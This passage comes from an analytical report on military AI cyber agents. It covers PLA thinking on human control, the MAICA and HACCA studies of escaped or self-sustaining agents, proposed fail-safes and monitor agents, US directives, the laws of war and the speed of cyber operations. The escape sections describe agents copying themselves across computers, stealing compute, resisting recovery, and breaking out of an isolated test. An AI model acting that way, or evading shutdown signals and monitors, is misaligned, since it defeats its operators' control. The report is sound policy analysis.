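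Published tests are rare. Агеев's short Russian article *Китайский военный ИИ во время испытаний превзошел реальных командиров* reports that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology tested a "digital chief of staff" against five experienced officers in simulated landings. He first writes that the AI made decisions 43% faster than the commanders, then that it helped commanders act 43% faster than before. These are different results, and five officers are too few to establish either. He also says, without giving evidence, that the PLA is already introducing the system at battalion level.

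### What the writers leave to commanders

Most of the writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied want people to stay in command. Some cite Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war, and others argue that machines lack ingenuity. They broadly agree that people should draw up the plans and decide when to start and stop fighting.

They disagree about the decisions in between. One writer wants commanders at every level to decide personally and calls total machine autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others would have people choose the targets and assign the missions, and then let weapons scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. A minority expect war to become so fast and complex that machines replace people completely.

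Two 2026 PLA Daily essays on 中国军网 show that the human's place in the loop remains an open question. *把握军事智能体建设规律* (Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao, August), on how to develop "military agents", recommends keeping a human in the loop, supported by AI. *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, November), on how combat systems evolve as they adopt AI, describes humans moving gradually from in the loop to on the loop, and perhaps eventually out of it.

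Sheng and colleagues object to tree-shaped command because reports move up and orders move down one level at a time. They propose that people write the rules of engagement, the limits of authority and the rules for cooperation in advance. A vast number of "micro-decision centres" could then act at the same time within those rules. People would become designers of rules and final arbiters. This arrangement closely resembles the command nodes that Salmond and colleagues proposed in Australia.

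People need time to intervene if they are to be the final arbiters. Sheng and colleagues want people to review the machine's work at points in the decision chain and to take over whenever the system's confidence is low. If each centre made one decision a second and had low confidence in 2% of them, it would refer 72 decisions an hour to people, and 1,000 centres would refer 72,000. The PLA would have to find enough staff, accept delays or let the machines act on low-confidence decisions.

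### Swarms and mixed formations

The Chinese writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied discussed swarms more than any other unmanned operation. One imagined thousands of cheap machines exhausting an enemy's expensive defences. According to Takagi, the 2023 articles compare swarms to flocks of birds or colonies of bees. Each machine responds to the others, and the group develops a "collective intelligence" that no single member has.

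PLA writers also use "swarm" for a different arrangement, the "mothership swarm", in which a large craft carries and commands smaller ones. NATO's researchers would call that a cohort, with the mothership as its coordinating member.

In the June 2026 essay on combat ecosystems, the system may organise itself only under authorisation, a condition that the comparison with bees leaves out. Within that limit, it can change priorities and switch to a reserve when a sensor or weapon fails.

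The usual principle for mixed formations is that people and machines should make up for each other's weaknesses. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found this kind of teamwork in 34 of the 52 articles they studied. Kong and colleagues want the PLA to specify which steps people lead and which agents complete alone, but do not list them. They recommend further study of how to organise and control swarms. They also call for several "safety valves", but do not describe any or explain how a commander could recall a swarm in the middle of an attack.

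The vocabulary can mislead readers looking for cyber weapons. Kong and colleagues use the ordinary Chinese word for an AI agent, but they include hardware in their definition and say that a military agent ultimately needs a weapon platform to be effective in combat. In Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study, "Trojan horse operations" refers to unmanned systems moving secretly into position for a surprise attack, not to malware.

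### Software agents and the Cyberspace Force

Two PLA writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample thought AI was becoming more important in cyber operations, and others expected attacks that would falsify an enemy's data or tamper with its command systems. They described what such attacks might achieve, but they did not describe a team of agents or how authority would be divided within it.

The newspaper essays of 2026 add little. Sheng and colleagues treat cyberattacks as a danger to the PLA's own command links. Zhang Yuqing's September essay on network security in the age of AI, 中国军网's *强军论坛｜筑牢智能时代的网络安全防线*, concentrates on soldiers' awareness, leaks and false information. 人民网's *浅析电磁空间博弈智能化演进* (2026) covers a related subject, the use of swarm intelligence and other AI in the contest for the electromagnetic spectrum.

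Chinese civilians discuss cyber agents more openly. China Daily's *AI agents seen reshaping cybersecurity* (2026) cites experts and officials who say that agents are becoming autonomous decision-makers and changing how cyber defence works. Зеркало.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ* reports national trials in which 251 teams from 151 organisations looked for vulnerabilities, detected attacks and watched for suspicious behaviour by AI agents. Neither article presents this work as the PLA's or shows that it has reached the armed forces, though it could.

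Just Security suggests that GTG-1002's espionage campaign can be read as a state testing autonomy piece by piece, but nobody has publicly linked the group to a PLA unit.

In 2024 the PLA split its Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber, electronic and psychological operations, into three parts. One of them, the Cyberspace Force, is dedicated to cyber operations. *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), from the Indian research institute Takshashila, argues that the new structure centralises expertise in offensive cyber operations and could make them more sophisticated, though it also brings risks. The reorganisation does not show how much the PLA's cyber experts delegate to software.

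An older article, published in the Chinese defence journal *Guofang Keji* in 2017, called for "unified command, unified control and unified coordination" in cyberspace, in a passage translated by The Republic of Agora (2025). Such central control could coexist with thousands of micro-decision centres, although the two seem opposed, if headquarters wrote the rules and the centres applied them.

Statecraft &amp; Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) dates American alarm about Chinese cyber power to May 2023, when the US government warned of Volt Typhoon, a broad set of state-sponsored intrusions. China's strength in this field need not come from agents. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States in Cyberspace* describes a supply of hundreds of thousands of trained people for the PLA and the Ministry of State Security. A force with that many specialists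 has less need for agents to handle its workload, though it may still need them for speed.

The public evidence on the PLA can be sorted as follows:

| Kind of evidence | AI in general | Cyber agents |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper essays | Many, mostly about decisions and drones | Almost none |
| Official doctrine | None public by mid-2024 | None known |
| Procurement | Several uses, including information warfare | No known contract |
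| Systems in use | Unconfirmed report of a planning aid in battalions | None confirmed |

The PLA keeps much of its cyber work secret, so the gaps in the last column are not proof that it has no agents.

### Doubts about data, trust and central command

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers were worried about the PLA's data. The PLA has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the intensity of combat. It still keeps some records on paper, and its services have trouble sharing the data they collect. An AI system trained on such data might work well in an exercise but fail in battle.

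The data shortage is probably less serious for cyber defence, because military networks face real intruders in peacetime. But an enemy can plant false data for defensive software to learn from. Several of the Chinese writers Bresnick reviewed thought that not knowing whether an enemy was already inside the network made AI even harder to trust.

They also complained that nobody can fully explain how current AI reaches its conclusions. Takagi found similar concerns in PLA Daily, where writers warned that unmanned weapons might disobey their operators and that military operations might move too fast for political leaders to keep up, turning a crisis into a war. He concludes that the PLA understands the dangers but is betting on AI anyway because it believes AI will create new forms of war with new rules. He compares this belief with the 1920s theory that bombers could win wars by themselves,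 which the Second World War disproved. But he also notes that Germany developed its ideas for fast tank warfare when tanks were still primitive.

Chinese authors may have more doubts than they publish. Bresnick notes that openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, so he also treated their recommendations as signs of weakness in the PLA. Many of these writers may also know little about secret projects, so their optimism is as hard to verify as their criticism.

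Spreading decisions among many machines would not remove the dangers of central command. Sheng and colleagues fear that one failed node could cause others to fail through their automatic decisions until the whole system collapsed. They propose a mesh of connections and a monitoring system that isolates faults quickly. The mesh would not prevent errors caused by the rules themselves, which every micro-decision centre would share. If headquarters sent a bad rule to 10,000 centres, all of them could make the same mistake at once.

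The quality of the rules would depend on the officers who wrote them. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for failings among its officers, but none of the 52 articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study proposed using AI to compensate for such failings. Under the system that Sheng and colleagues describe, officers would make fewer decisions in battle but would need better judgement beforehand, because machines would apply their instructions faster than anyone could correct them.

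## Two warnings about military cyber agents, and the rules proposed for them

ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements are based on the assumption that a commander can give an agent a goal, lose contact with it and still get the intended result. Two groups of researchers have warned about what could happen if it is wrong. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that such an agent could escape its makers and cause a catastrophe. In 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a study of what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs). Its researchers summarise the study in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

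### How a MAICA could escape control

A Military AI Cyber Agent (MAICA) is a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, argue that states could soon build one and have strong reasons to do so, and that an escaped MAICA would be much harder to stop than a runaway robot.

In their design, a coordinating agent called the "operations module" takes a goal from a state, makes a plan and directs executing agents, which are specialised modules that gather information, write code or do other jobs. They say that AI tools can already do most of the work in the first six of the seven stages in a standard model of a cyberattack, but not in the last, in which the attacker pursues the final objective. They admit that a reliable operations module was possible but did not yet exist.

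That admission weakens the first step considerably. If software succeeded at each of the seven stages 90% of the time and any failure ended the operation, the whole sequence would succeed only about 48% of the time. If the missing operations module detected each failure and retried the stage once with the same odds, the figure would rise to about 93%, so that module is the part that would turn a set of useful tools into an autonomous agent.

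The specialised tools have improved quickly since then. According to Just Security, the security firm Irregular found that leading models scored near zero on expert-level attack problems until mid-2025 but 60% by late autumn. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical", as it reported in *Path to Astra*.

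Progress on coordination is harder to judge. GTG-1002's framework coordinated agents in 2025, but people built it and made the main decisions. In the attack on Hugging Face, coordinating agents emerged without such a framework, but they pursued a goal that no commander had set. Neither case shows that an agent can reliably direct a long campaign towards the goal it was given.

For the second step, Dubber and Lazar note that states already threaten one another's electricity, fuel and water supplies, and that an agent could make those threats stronger. A MAICA could also act as a "cyber dead hand", retaliating by itself if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut its connections. They think this would appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons, and that competition would push states to field MAICAs before testing them fully.

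The dead hand is a doubtful reason to build autonomous agents, because it deters only an enemy who believes it works. Dubber and Lazar observe, in their discussion of treaties, that disclosing the weakness a cyber weapon exploits destroys the weapon's value. A state could announce a dead hand without giving details, but its enemy might dismiss the announcement as a bluff. Saving labour and reaching disconnected networks are more convincing reasons, but neither is specific to attacks on power and water.

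The third step is that a MAICA needs no fuel or ammunition, whereas a robot that escapes control soon runs out of both. A MAICA could also copy itself to computers in many countries or divide its model among them. Defenders would have to find every copy and might never be sure they had.

But software needs computing power. If each copy of a large model required eight processors at $2 an hour each, 100 copies would cost $38,400 a day. A MAICA could steal the computing power, but the owners would then have unexplained bills and slow machines to investigate. Dubber and Lazar accept that poor connections would slow a model spread across the internet, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

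They also answer two objections. One is that defenders would notice such large programs moving between computers. They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected in time. Those thefts show that a large transfer can escape notice, but running a large model on other people's computers for months would be much harder to hide.

The other objection is that autonomous software breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can interpret networks more easily than a battlefield, because data travels in standard, labelled formats. The labels may help an agent navigate a network, but they do not show whether a computer runs a hospital ward. Dubber and Lazar also cite WannaCry and NotPetya, worms that could not adapt but caused over $14 billion of damage in 2017. Since software can do that much damage without being intelligent,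 a MAICA would not have to be very reliable to be dangerous.

Much of their practical advice would be sensible even if nobody ever built a MAICA, because it would also limit the damage from an ordinary worm. They want the operators of power and water systems to segment their networks, keep manual controls and store essential records in non-digital form. They also urge governments not to give MAICAs to proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to control them.

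### What counts as a HACCA

The institute says a HACCA must, at a minimum, run a whole campaign that would now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Elsewhere it gives the minimum as ten hackers and up to a million dollars, so the threshold is inexact. Just Security gives the 2015 theft of security-clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management as an example of such a campaign. GTG-1002 came close to the threshold on labour, since Klein thought its work would have needed about ten people, but it fell short on autonomy.

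HACCAs would attract states partly because skilled operators are scarce. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the attackers used up the resources they had started with. This shortage is a problem of workload rather than speed, and agents that could prepare new operations would ease it.

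The institute suggests that HACCAs may become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It extrapolates from the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In software engineering, a model released in December 2025 reached 6 hours 34 minutes. Reaching a working month, or about 192 hours, would take 4.9 more doublings, which at seven months each means late 2028.

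The date depends heavily on the doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a related measure, which would bring the date forward to the second half of 2027. But succeeding in half of all attempts is a low standard for an operation that one mistake can expose. At 80% reliability, the same model could manage only 55-minute tasks. The institute calls its dates a rough sketch.

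### War by accident

The institute does not expect HACCAs to make governments much more willing to start a war. Rival states have attacked one another's networks for decades with little serious escalation, and no government treated NotPetya as grounds for war. People controlled these operations and could usually pause or abandon them.

An accident is more worrying. Armed forces use some of the same satellites and networks for conventional and nuclear missions, so an agent sent to disrupt a conventional headquarters could spread to a system that also carries nuclear warnings. In a crisis, the other government might interpret this as preparation for a first strike and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. Leaders might have little time to establish what had happened, since a Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States.

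Cheaper operations would probably mean more operations and more chances for an accident. If each operation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally reaching a nuclear-linked system, the risk of at least one such accident would be about 10% over 100 operations and 63% over 1,000. Nobody knows the real probability. Most accidents would not lead to war, because the other side would have to notice the intrusion, misread it and act before anyone explained it. Senior US commanders have judged the cyber threat to their present nuclear command systems to be "fairly minimal" because old equipment has few connections, though modernisation may remove that protection.

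The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* claims that when AI reacts to AI, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds. It gives no evidence, and the figure is misleading for nuclear war. Agents might exchange hundreds of moves before anyone made a phone call, but people would still decide whether to launch. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have said they prefer to keep AI out of that decision. A more realistic danger is that leaders would have a few minutes to explain an intrusion but couldn't do so because their own agent had not reported what it was doing.

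### Lost control and the proposed safeguards

A HACCA might pursue its goal in a way its operators did not intend, or an enemy might take it over. Several agents might also interact unpredictably, as automated trading systems did in the 2010 "flash crash", when they disrupted financial markets faster than people could respond.

An escaped agent would become a lasting threat only if it had enough money or computing power to keep running, could preserve its aims, and could resist its operators' attempts to recover it. The institute thinks early HACCAs would probably fail, but later ones might become "roaches of the internet", a nuisance that the authorities could contain but not eliminate. The institute is less confident about what would happen if agents learned to improve themselves efficiently.

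For states that deploy HACCAs anyway, the institute wants executive-level approval of high-risk offensive operations, based on a written risk assessment. The United States already requires similar approval for covert action. The institute also suggests that agents sent to destroy physical systems should always have a human on the loop. Taken literally, this rule would forbid disconnected agents from destroying anything physical, yet the institute expects many HACCAs to work without regular contact to stay hidden.

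Fail-safes can partly substitute for supervision. One would be a shutdown signal known only to the deploying state. Another would be a simpler agent that accompanied the main one, checked its behaviour and shut it down if something looked wrong. Both would have to resist enemy interference while controlling software built to defeat security measures. The institute concedes that much of the necessary technology is immature.

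It recommends that automatic shutdowns err on the side of stopping the agent, which could end many missions needlessly. If the second agent made a check every hour for 90 days, or 2,160 checks, and raised a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, about 88% of missions would end for no reason. Commanders would be tempted to make the checks less sensitive, so the rules would also have to specify who could change the checks.

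The institute also proposes that states promise not to use HACCAs against nuclear command, control and communications systems, and confirm that existing norms against attacking hospitals and power grids apply to agents. The nuclear promise would rule out deliberate attacks, but the danger the institute describes is accidental. An agent cannot avoid a system it does not recognise, and no state is likely to publish which networks its nuclear forces use. To keep the promise reliably, a state would have to keep its agents out of a much wider range of military networks, especially during a crisis, when commanders might most want to use the agents.

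The two warnings differ in emphasis:

| | Dubber and Lazar | The institute |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Fully autonomous military cyber agents | Agents above a set level of performance, whoever owns them |
| Main obstacle | Combining existing tools reliably | Planning and recovering from errors over long campaigns |
| Greatest danger | An escaped agent attacks essential services | A nuclear crisis by accident, or an escaped agent that sustains itself |
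| Rules for a state's own agents | Limits on sharing them | Authorisation, fail-safes and forbidden targets |

The institute's view on lost control is more persuasive because it accounts for what an escaped agent would need to keep running. But the Hugging Face incident supports Dubber and Lazar on one point, since it showed that agents can break out of a supposedly isolated test without anyone deploying them.

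### Does Directive 3000.09 cover cyber agents?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 would be the obvious place for US rules, but its 2023 text excludes cyberspace capabilities. The directive covers "kinetic or non-kinetic" force, so the lack of physical force in cyber operations does not fully explain the exclusion. The directive could apply to an autonomous weapon that jammed a radar, but it would not apply to an agent that disabled the same radar through its software.

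The Department of Defense directive requires weapons within its scope to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its other requirements, as listed by the Congressional Research Service, include training, regularly reviewed doctrine and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The directive imposes none of these requirements on cyber agents, though other orders might.

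The exclusion may not last. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the White House ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026, due by 3 September, with annual reviews after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether a revised text would keep the exclusion. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets, as well as the drone that strikes them. That change would not cover cyber agents unless the Pentagon also removed the exclusion.

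The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, has separate rules for testing cyber capabilities. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) took effect on 15 July. Tests can show how an agent behaves, but a commander also needs rules on who may launch it and what it may do alone. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would add requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities". That phrase could include cyber agents, depending on how the bill defines it.

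Allied policies use broader terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's principle for AI in defence that "clear human responsibility shall apply", and the British standard of "appropriate human oversight". A cyber agent would not be exempt from these principles merely because it is not a conventional weapon. But whoever applies the British standard must make the difficult decision about what oversight is appropriate.

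### The laws of war and an agent that chooses its path

International law applies even where a Pentagon directive does not. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn examined autonomous cyber capabilities under existing law in a 2021 volume. Legal duties fall on states and people, so the main problem is how a commander can meet those duties when an agent makes some of the choices.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at military targets. The *Tallinn Manual*, which lawyers wrote at the centre's invitation, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. An agent that passed through a hospital computer on the way to its target might not have attacked it, but could have if it disabled the computer. The principle therefore applies to any system the agent attacks along its route, as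 well as to the final target.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander has to judge this before launch, but the agent's later choice of route can change the answer. Suppose an agent goes through a hospital network on 20% of its missions and disrupts the hospital in 5% of those cases. The risk of disrupting the hospital is 1% before launch, which a commander might accept to disable an important air-defence system, but it rises to 5% once the agent enters the hospital network.

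A person watching the agent could reconsider at that point. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the civilian harm would be excessive. The commander of a silent agent cannot reconsider once it reaches the hospital, so either the agent must be able to recognise the hospital and turn back, or the commander must exclude such routes in advance. An agent with neither safeguard might still be lawful in a closed military network that it could not leave.

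The institute suggests that some HACCA operations may be inherently indiscriminate because the risk of losing control is so high. If so, choosing a military target would not make them lawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons before using them, and they would need to repeat the review of an agent that learns as its behaviour changed. The United States is not a party but could apply the same procedure voluntarily.

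A state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their instructions, so state responsibility is clearer than Guarino feared when he asked whether the law should treat an agent like an official. If an officer launches an agent that disables a power station, the state is responsible even if the software chose the target. The victim must still prove who launched the agent, and an agent that deletes itself may destroy the evidence.

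Holding individuals responsible is harder. The Cipher Brief says the law is unclear on whether the developer, the operator or the commander should answer for an agent's error. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who took reasonable care may have had neither. The state might then owe compensation even though nobody committed a crime.

States also have a duty to take reasonable measures against serious harm to other countries from activities within their jurisdiction, and a growing number of them accept that this duty applies in cyberspace. It could cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory before anyone launched it. The laws of war do not govern peacetime espionage, so domestic rules on authorisation matter most there.

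### The case against new rules

Neither Dubber and Lazar nor the institute supports a general ban. Offensive cyber tools are relatively cheap and easy to deny, so weak states have good reasons to keep them. The tools also spread easily. After a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, other attackers soon used them. A ban might restrain careful governments while criminals and reckless states kept using these tools. Dubber and Lazar fear a ban could also make defenders complacent.

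The Cipher Brief proposes a treaty to verify that a human stays on the loop, but verification would be very difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check an agent they would have to examine its code, which could reveal the weaknesses it exploits and make the agent useless. Even then, the owner could switch off human supervision after the inspectors left. Dubber and Lazar also note that earlier formal efforts to agree on norms for cyberspace failed, though they acknowledge that some informal ones have made progress.

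These objections are strong against a treaty limiting how much autonomy agents may have, but much weaker against rules that protect the state adopting them. Senior approval and a reliable fail-safe reduce the chance that a state's own agent will damage its networks or those of its allies, whatever its rivals do. Keeping agents away from nuclear command systems also protects the state, because a government that frightens a nuclear-armed rival by mistake endangers its own population.

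Requiring a human on the loop could put a military at a greater disadvantage. A side whose agents may not act in disconnected networks gives up targets that a rival without this restriction could reach, and it might also lose time wherever a person had to intervene. A government would have to weigh those losses against the harm an unsupervised agent could do, and a rival's decision to accept that risk would not settle the matter.

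## Does tempo force decisions onto machines?

How much a government loses by requiring human approval depends on how long the approval takes and how much damage the enemy can do in the meantime. Officers who argue that tempo forces decisions onto machines usually describe only the enemy's speed. Reconnaissance and the development of attack tools used to take months or years. In August 2026 Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who commands Air Forces Cyber, said that AI agents now "compress those actions into minutes and seconds", according to ExecutiveGov. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, warns that attacks will progress "at the speed of LLM token generation", meaning as fast as a large language model can write.

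A commander could accept both statements and still not know which decisions to delegate. Hensley's own strategy has four priorities: monitoring and hardening networks around the clock, protecting the most critical ones first, limiting an enemy's movement inside US networks, and modernising the networks' security design. People could still make the important decisions under all four. The Army's AI TTX 2.0 exercise doesn't settle the matter either, because its scenario assumed that the enemy would be fast.

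### Signal speed and decision speed

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal crosses 10,000 km in about 50 milliseconds. Choosing an action can take far longer. If a language model needs five seconds, the signal's journey accounts for only 1% of the total time. A worm can act faster because its makers chose its actions in advance.

*Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) describes an intrusion in which an agent issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or one every 3.2 seconds on average. The figures come from Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, who said the agent was used by VAULT PANDA, a group the company links to China. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and Meyers was speaking at its own conference, so the example is probably among its most striking.

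No supervisor could approve an action every three seconds. Approving 1,100 actions at 15 minutes each would take 275 hours. But a defender does not need to respond to each command separately. An analyst who noticed the intrusion after ten minutes and disconnected the computer five minutes later would have prevented about three-quarters of the commands.

Wilson and Donnelly go much further in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, arguing that in a war between AI systems, decisions would come "too rapidly for human cognition to participate" and meaningful human control would be largely an illusion. They cite an IT services company for the first point, and acknowledge that fully autonomous war of this kind is not currently possible.

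### What a 15-minute approval costs

Suppose a defensive agent takes 10 seconds to confirm an alert, 20 to choose a response and 2 to carry it out. Without human approval, the whole process takes 32 seconds. If a person needs 15 minutes to approve the response, the total rises to 932 seconds, and approval accounts for about 97% of it. In a 90-day offensive campaign, the same 15 minutes would be about 0.01% of the total.

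These percentages show where the time goes. To judge whether the delay matters, a commander also has to compare the damage done while waiting with the harm from mistakes that a person would prevent. Let *A* be the number of minutes approval takes, *D* the damage done in each minute of waiting, *q* the probability that the agent is wrong and a person would catch the error, and *H* the harm that the error would cause. On average, delegating the decision to the agent does less harm when *A* × *D* is greater than *q* × *H*.

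In these invented examples, *A* is 15 and *q* is 5%:

| Decision | Damage from waiting (*A* × *D*) | Harm a person would prevent (*q* × *H*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an office computer for an hour | 15 × 1 = 15 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | Delegate |
| Erase a server that directs artillery | 15 × 1 = 15 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | Wait |
| Start a 90-day operation abroad | 15 × 0.001 = 0.015 | 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 | Wait |

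The first two decisions are equally urgent, but only the first is a good candidate for delegation, because wrongly disconnecting an office computer does little harm and a technician can reconnect it. Starting an operation abroad is a poor candidate, because waiting does almost no harm and a mistake could set off an international crisis.

A quick, reversible action can also give people time to consider a drastic one. If an agent disconnects the artillery server at once, the intruder can't spread from it, and an officer can take an hour to decide whether to erase the server. This works only if the unit can manage without it for that hour.

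Even when a person has time to approve one response, there may not be time to approve many. If 1,000 alerts arrive together and each approval takes 15 minutes, approving a response to every alert would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks for one person. A force could hire more staff if the alerts could wait. But if each intruder would do serious damage within half an hour, the force would need about 500 people ready at once, because each could approve only two responses in that time.

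But the number of events can be far higher than the number of decisions they require. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. If they all came through one stolen account, a person could stop them with one decision to block that account.

The company also found that leads (signs of possible trouble for analysts to investigate) triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. This suggests a growing workload, but the size of the increase depends on how many leads agents triggered to begin with. For example, if agents triggered 100 leads and people triggered 10,000, growth of 25% and 10% would add 25 leads from agents and 1,000 from people.

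### Authority granted in advance

A commander can approve a type of response before an attack, which avoids the delay without leaving the decision to the agent's judgement. For example, the commander might let the agent disconnect, for up to one hour, any office computer that contacts a known hostile address. The response then takes 32 seconds again.

The disadvantage is that the commander must decide without seeing the particular case. Suppose officers spend 20 hours writing and checking the rule, and it covers 1,000 alerts. They save 230 hours compared with approving each alert separately. If the rule is wrong in 2% of cases, the agent will disconnect 20 computers needlessly, so the one-hour limit is important.

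In a 90-day campaign, deciding everything at the start is usually a bad choice, because it would save a few minutes but prevent the commander from acting on three months of new information. If the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in week ten, a commander who had kept the final decision could call off the attack.

When an enemy cuts the link, approval has to wait until it is restored, so software or people on the spot have to make some decisions. Kott and Théron argue that agents are necessary largely because of this problem, and figures on the speed of attacks neither support nor refute that reasoning.

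### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven autonomous systems competed in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Each had to find weaknesses in a set of programs, repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies. People took no part once the final had begun. The contest showed that software could make a series of attack and defence decisions alone, including whether a repair was worth making.

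DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge was a poor test of whether the pace of cyber operations requires autonomous decisions. No system had to wait for human approval, so nobody could measure how much waiting would have hurt performance. Mayhem won even though it stopped producing attacks and repairs for part of the final, so constant activity was not essential even in a contest between machines. It then competed against human teams in the DEF CON hacking contest and finished last.

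Dotterrer and colleagues point out that the systems could handle only the program formats and kinds of weakness that the organisers had set beforehand. The systems' methods did not transfer well to varied software or unpredictable networks. Language models have since removed some of these limits, because they can interpret unfamiliar code and adjust a plan when it fails. The 2016 result is therefore an outdated measure of what agents can do, and it never measured how fast a real attack unfolds.

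### From intrusion to spread

The most common measure of that speed is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's entry and the first move to another computer. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds.

A defender who needs 15 minutes and 32 seconds to respond, including approval, would have more than 13 minutes to spare against an intruder who took exactly 29 minutes, if the alert came immediately. The same defender would be far too late against the fastest intruder. The agent acting without approval would also be too late, because its response takes 32 seconds. Only a measure already in place, such as a barrier between the two computers, would have stopped that intruder from spreading.

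The average doesn't show how often a 15-minute approval would be too slow. Two intrusions that took 27 seconds and 57 minutes 33 seconds would also average 29 minutes, but the approval would come in time only for the second. A commander would need to know how many intrusions take less time than the unit needs to respond. The figures also describe criminals, who often want to reach as many computers as possible before anyone reacts, while a spy may prefer to move slowly.

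Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that when one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main reason is that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original intrusion. The groups agree to this beforehand, much as a commander can decide in advance what a defensive agent may do.

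Defenders also have less time to repair known weaknesses. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that attackers used 91% of a group of vulnerabilities within 48 hours, and one of them within 35 minutes. The group includes only vulnerabilities that had published working example code and that CrowdStrike saw attackers use, so it leaves out many that nobody exploited. A weekly repair schedule would be too slow for most of this group. A 15-minute wait for approval would matter much less, unless the repair was ready within minutes.

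Other intrusions last for weeks. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time an intruder remained undetected rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, largely because of long-term espionage and North Koreans working in companies' IT departments. If an intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days, waiting 15 minutes for approval adds less than 0.1% to the time before the defenders respond. Detecting the intruder a day earlier would save them much more time than letting software act without approval.

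The speed version of the tempo claim therefore holds for the first minutes of some attacks, and those minutes can matter a great deal. The evidence doesn't cover every decision in a cyber operation, and most of it comes from companies that sell faster defences.

### The UK's network-attack ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its results are useful because AISI does not sell security products and says clearly what each range lacks.

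*The Last Ones* is a range with 32 steps, from first looking around a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. A newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten, and in three of ten on a second range, *Cooling Tower*, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

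The models began with access to these networks and faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI compared progress with the number of tokens the models used, which measures computing effort, not elapsed time. The results therefore show that a model could carry out a long attack by itself, but not that it could do so before a defender reacted.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, *Zero Energy*, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Its computers had automated protection, and its builders had left no deliberate route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

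| Range | Defences | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | No active defenders | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 | Estimated 20 hours for a person |
| Cooling Tower | No active defenders | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | Not given |
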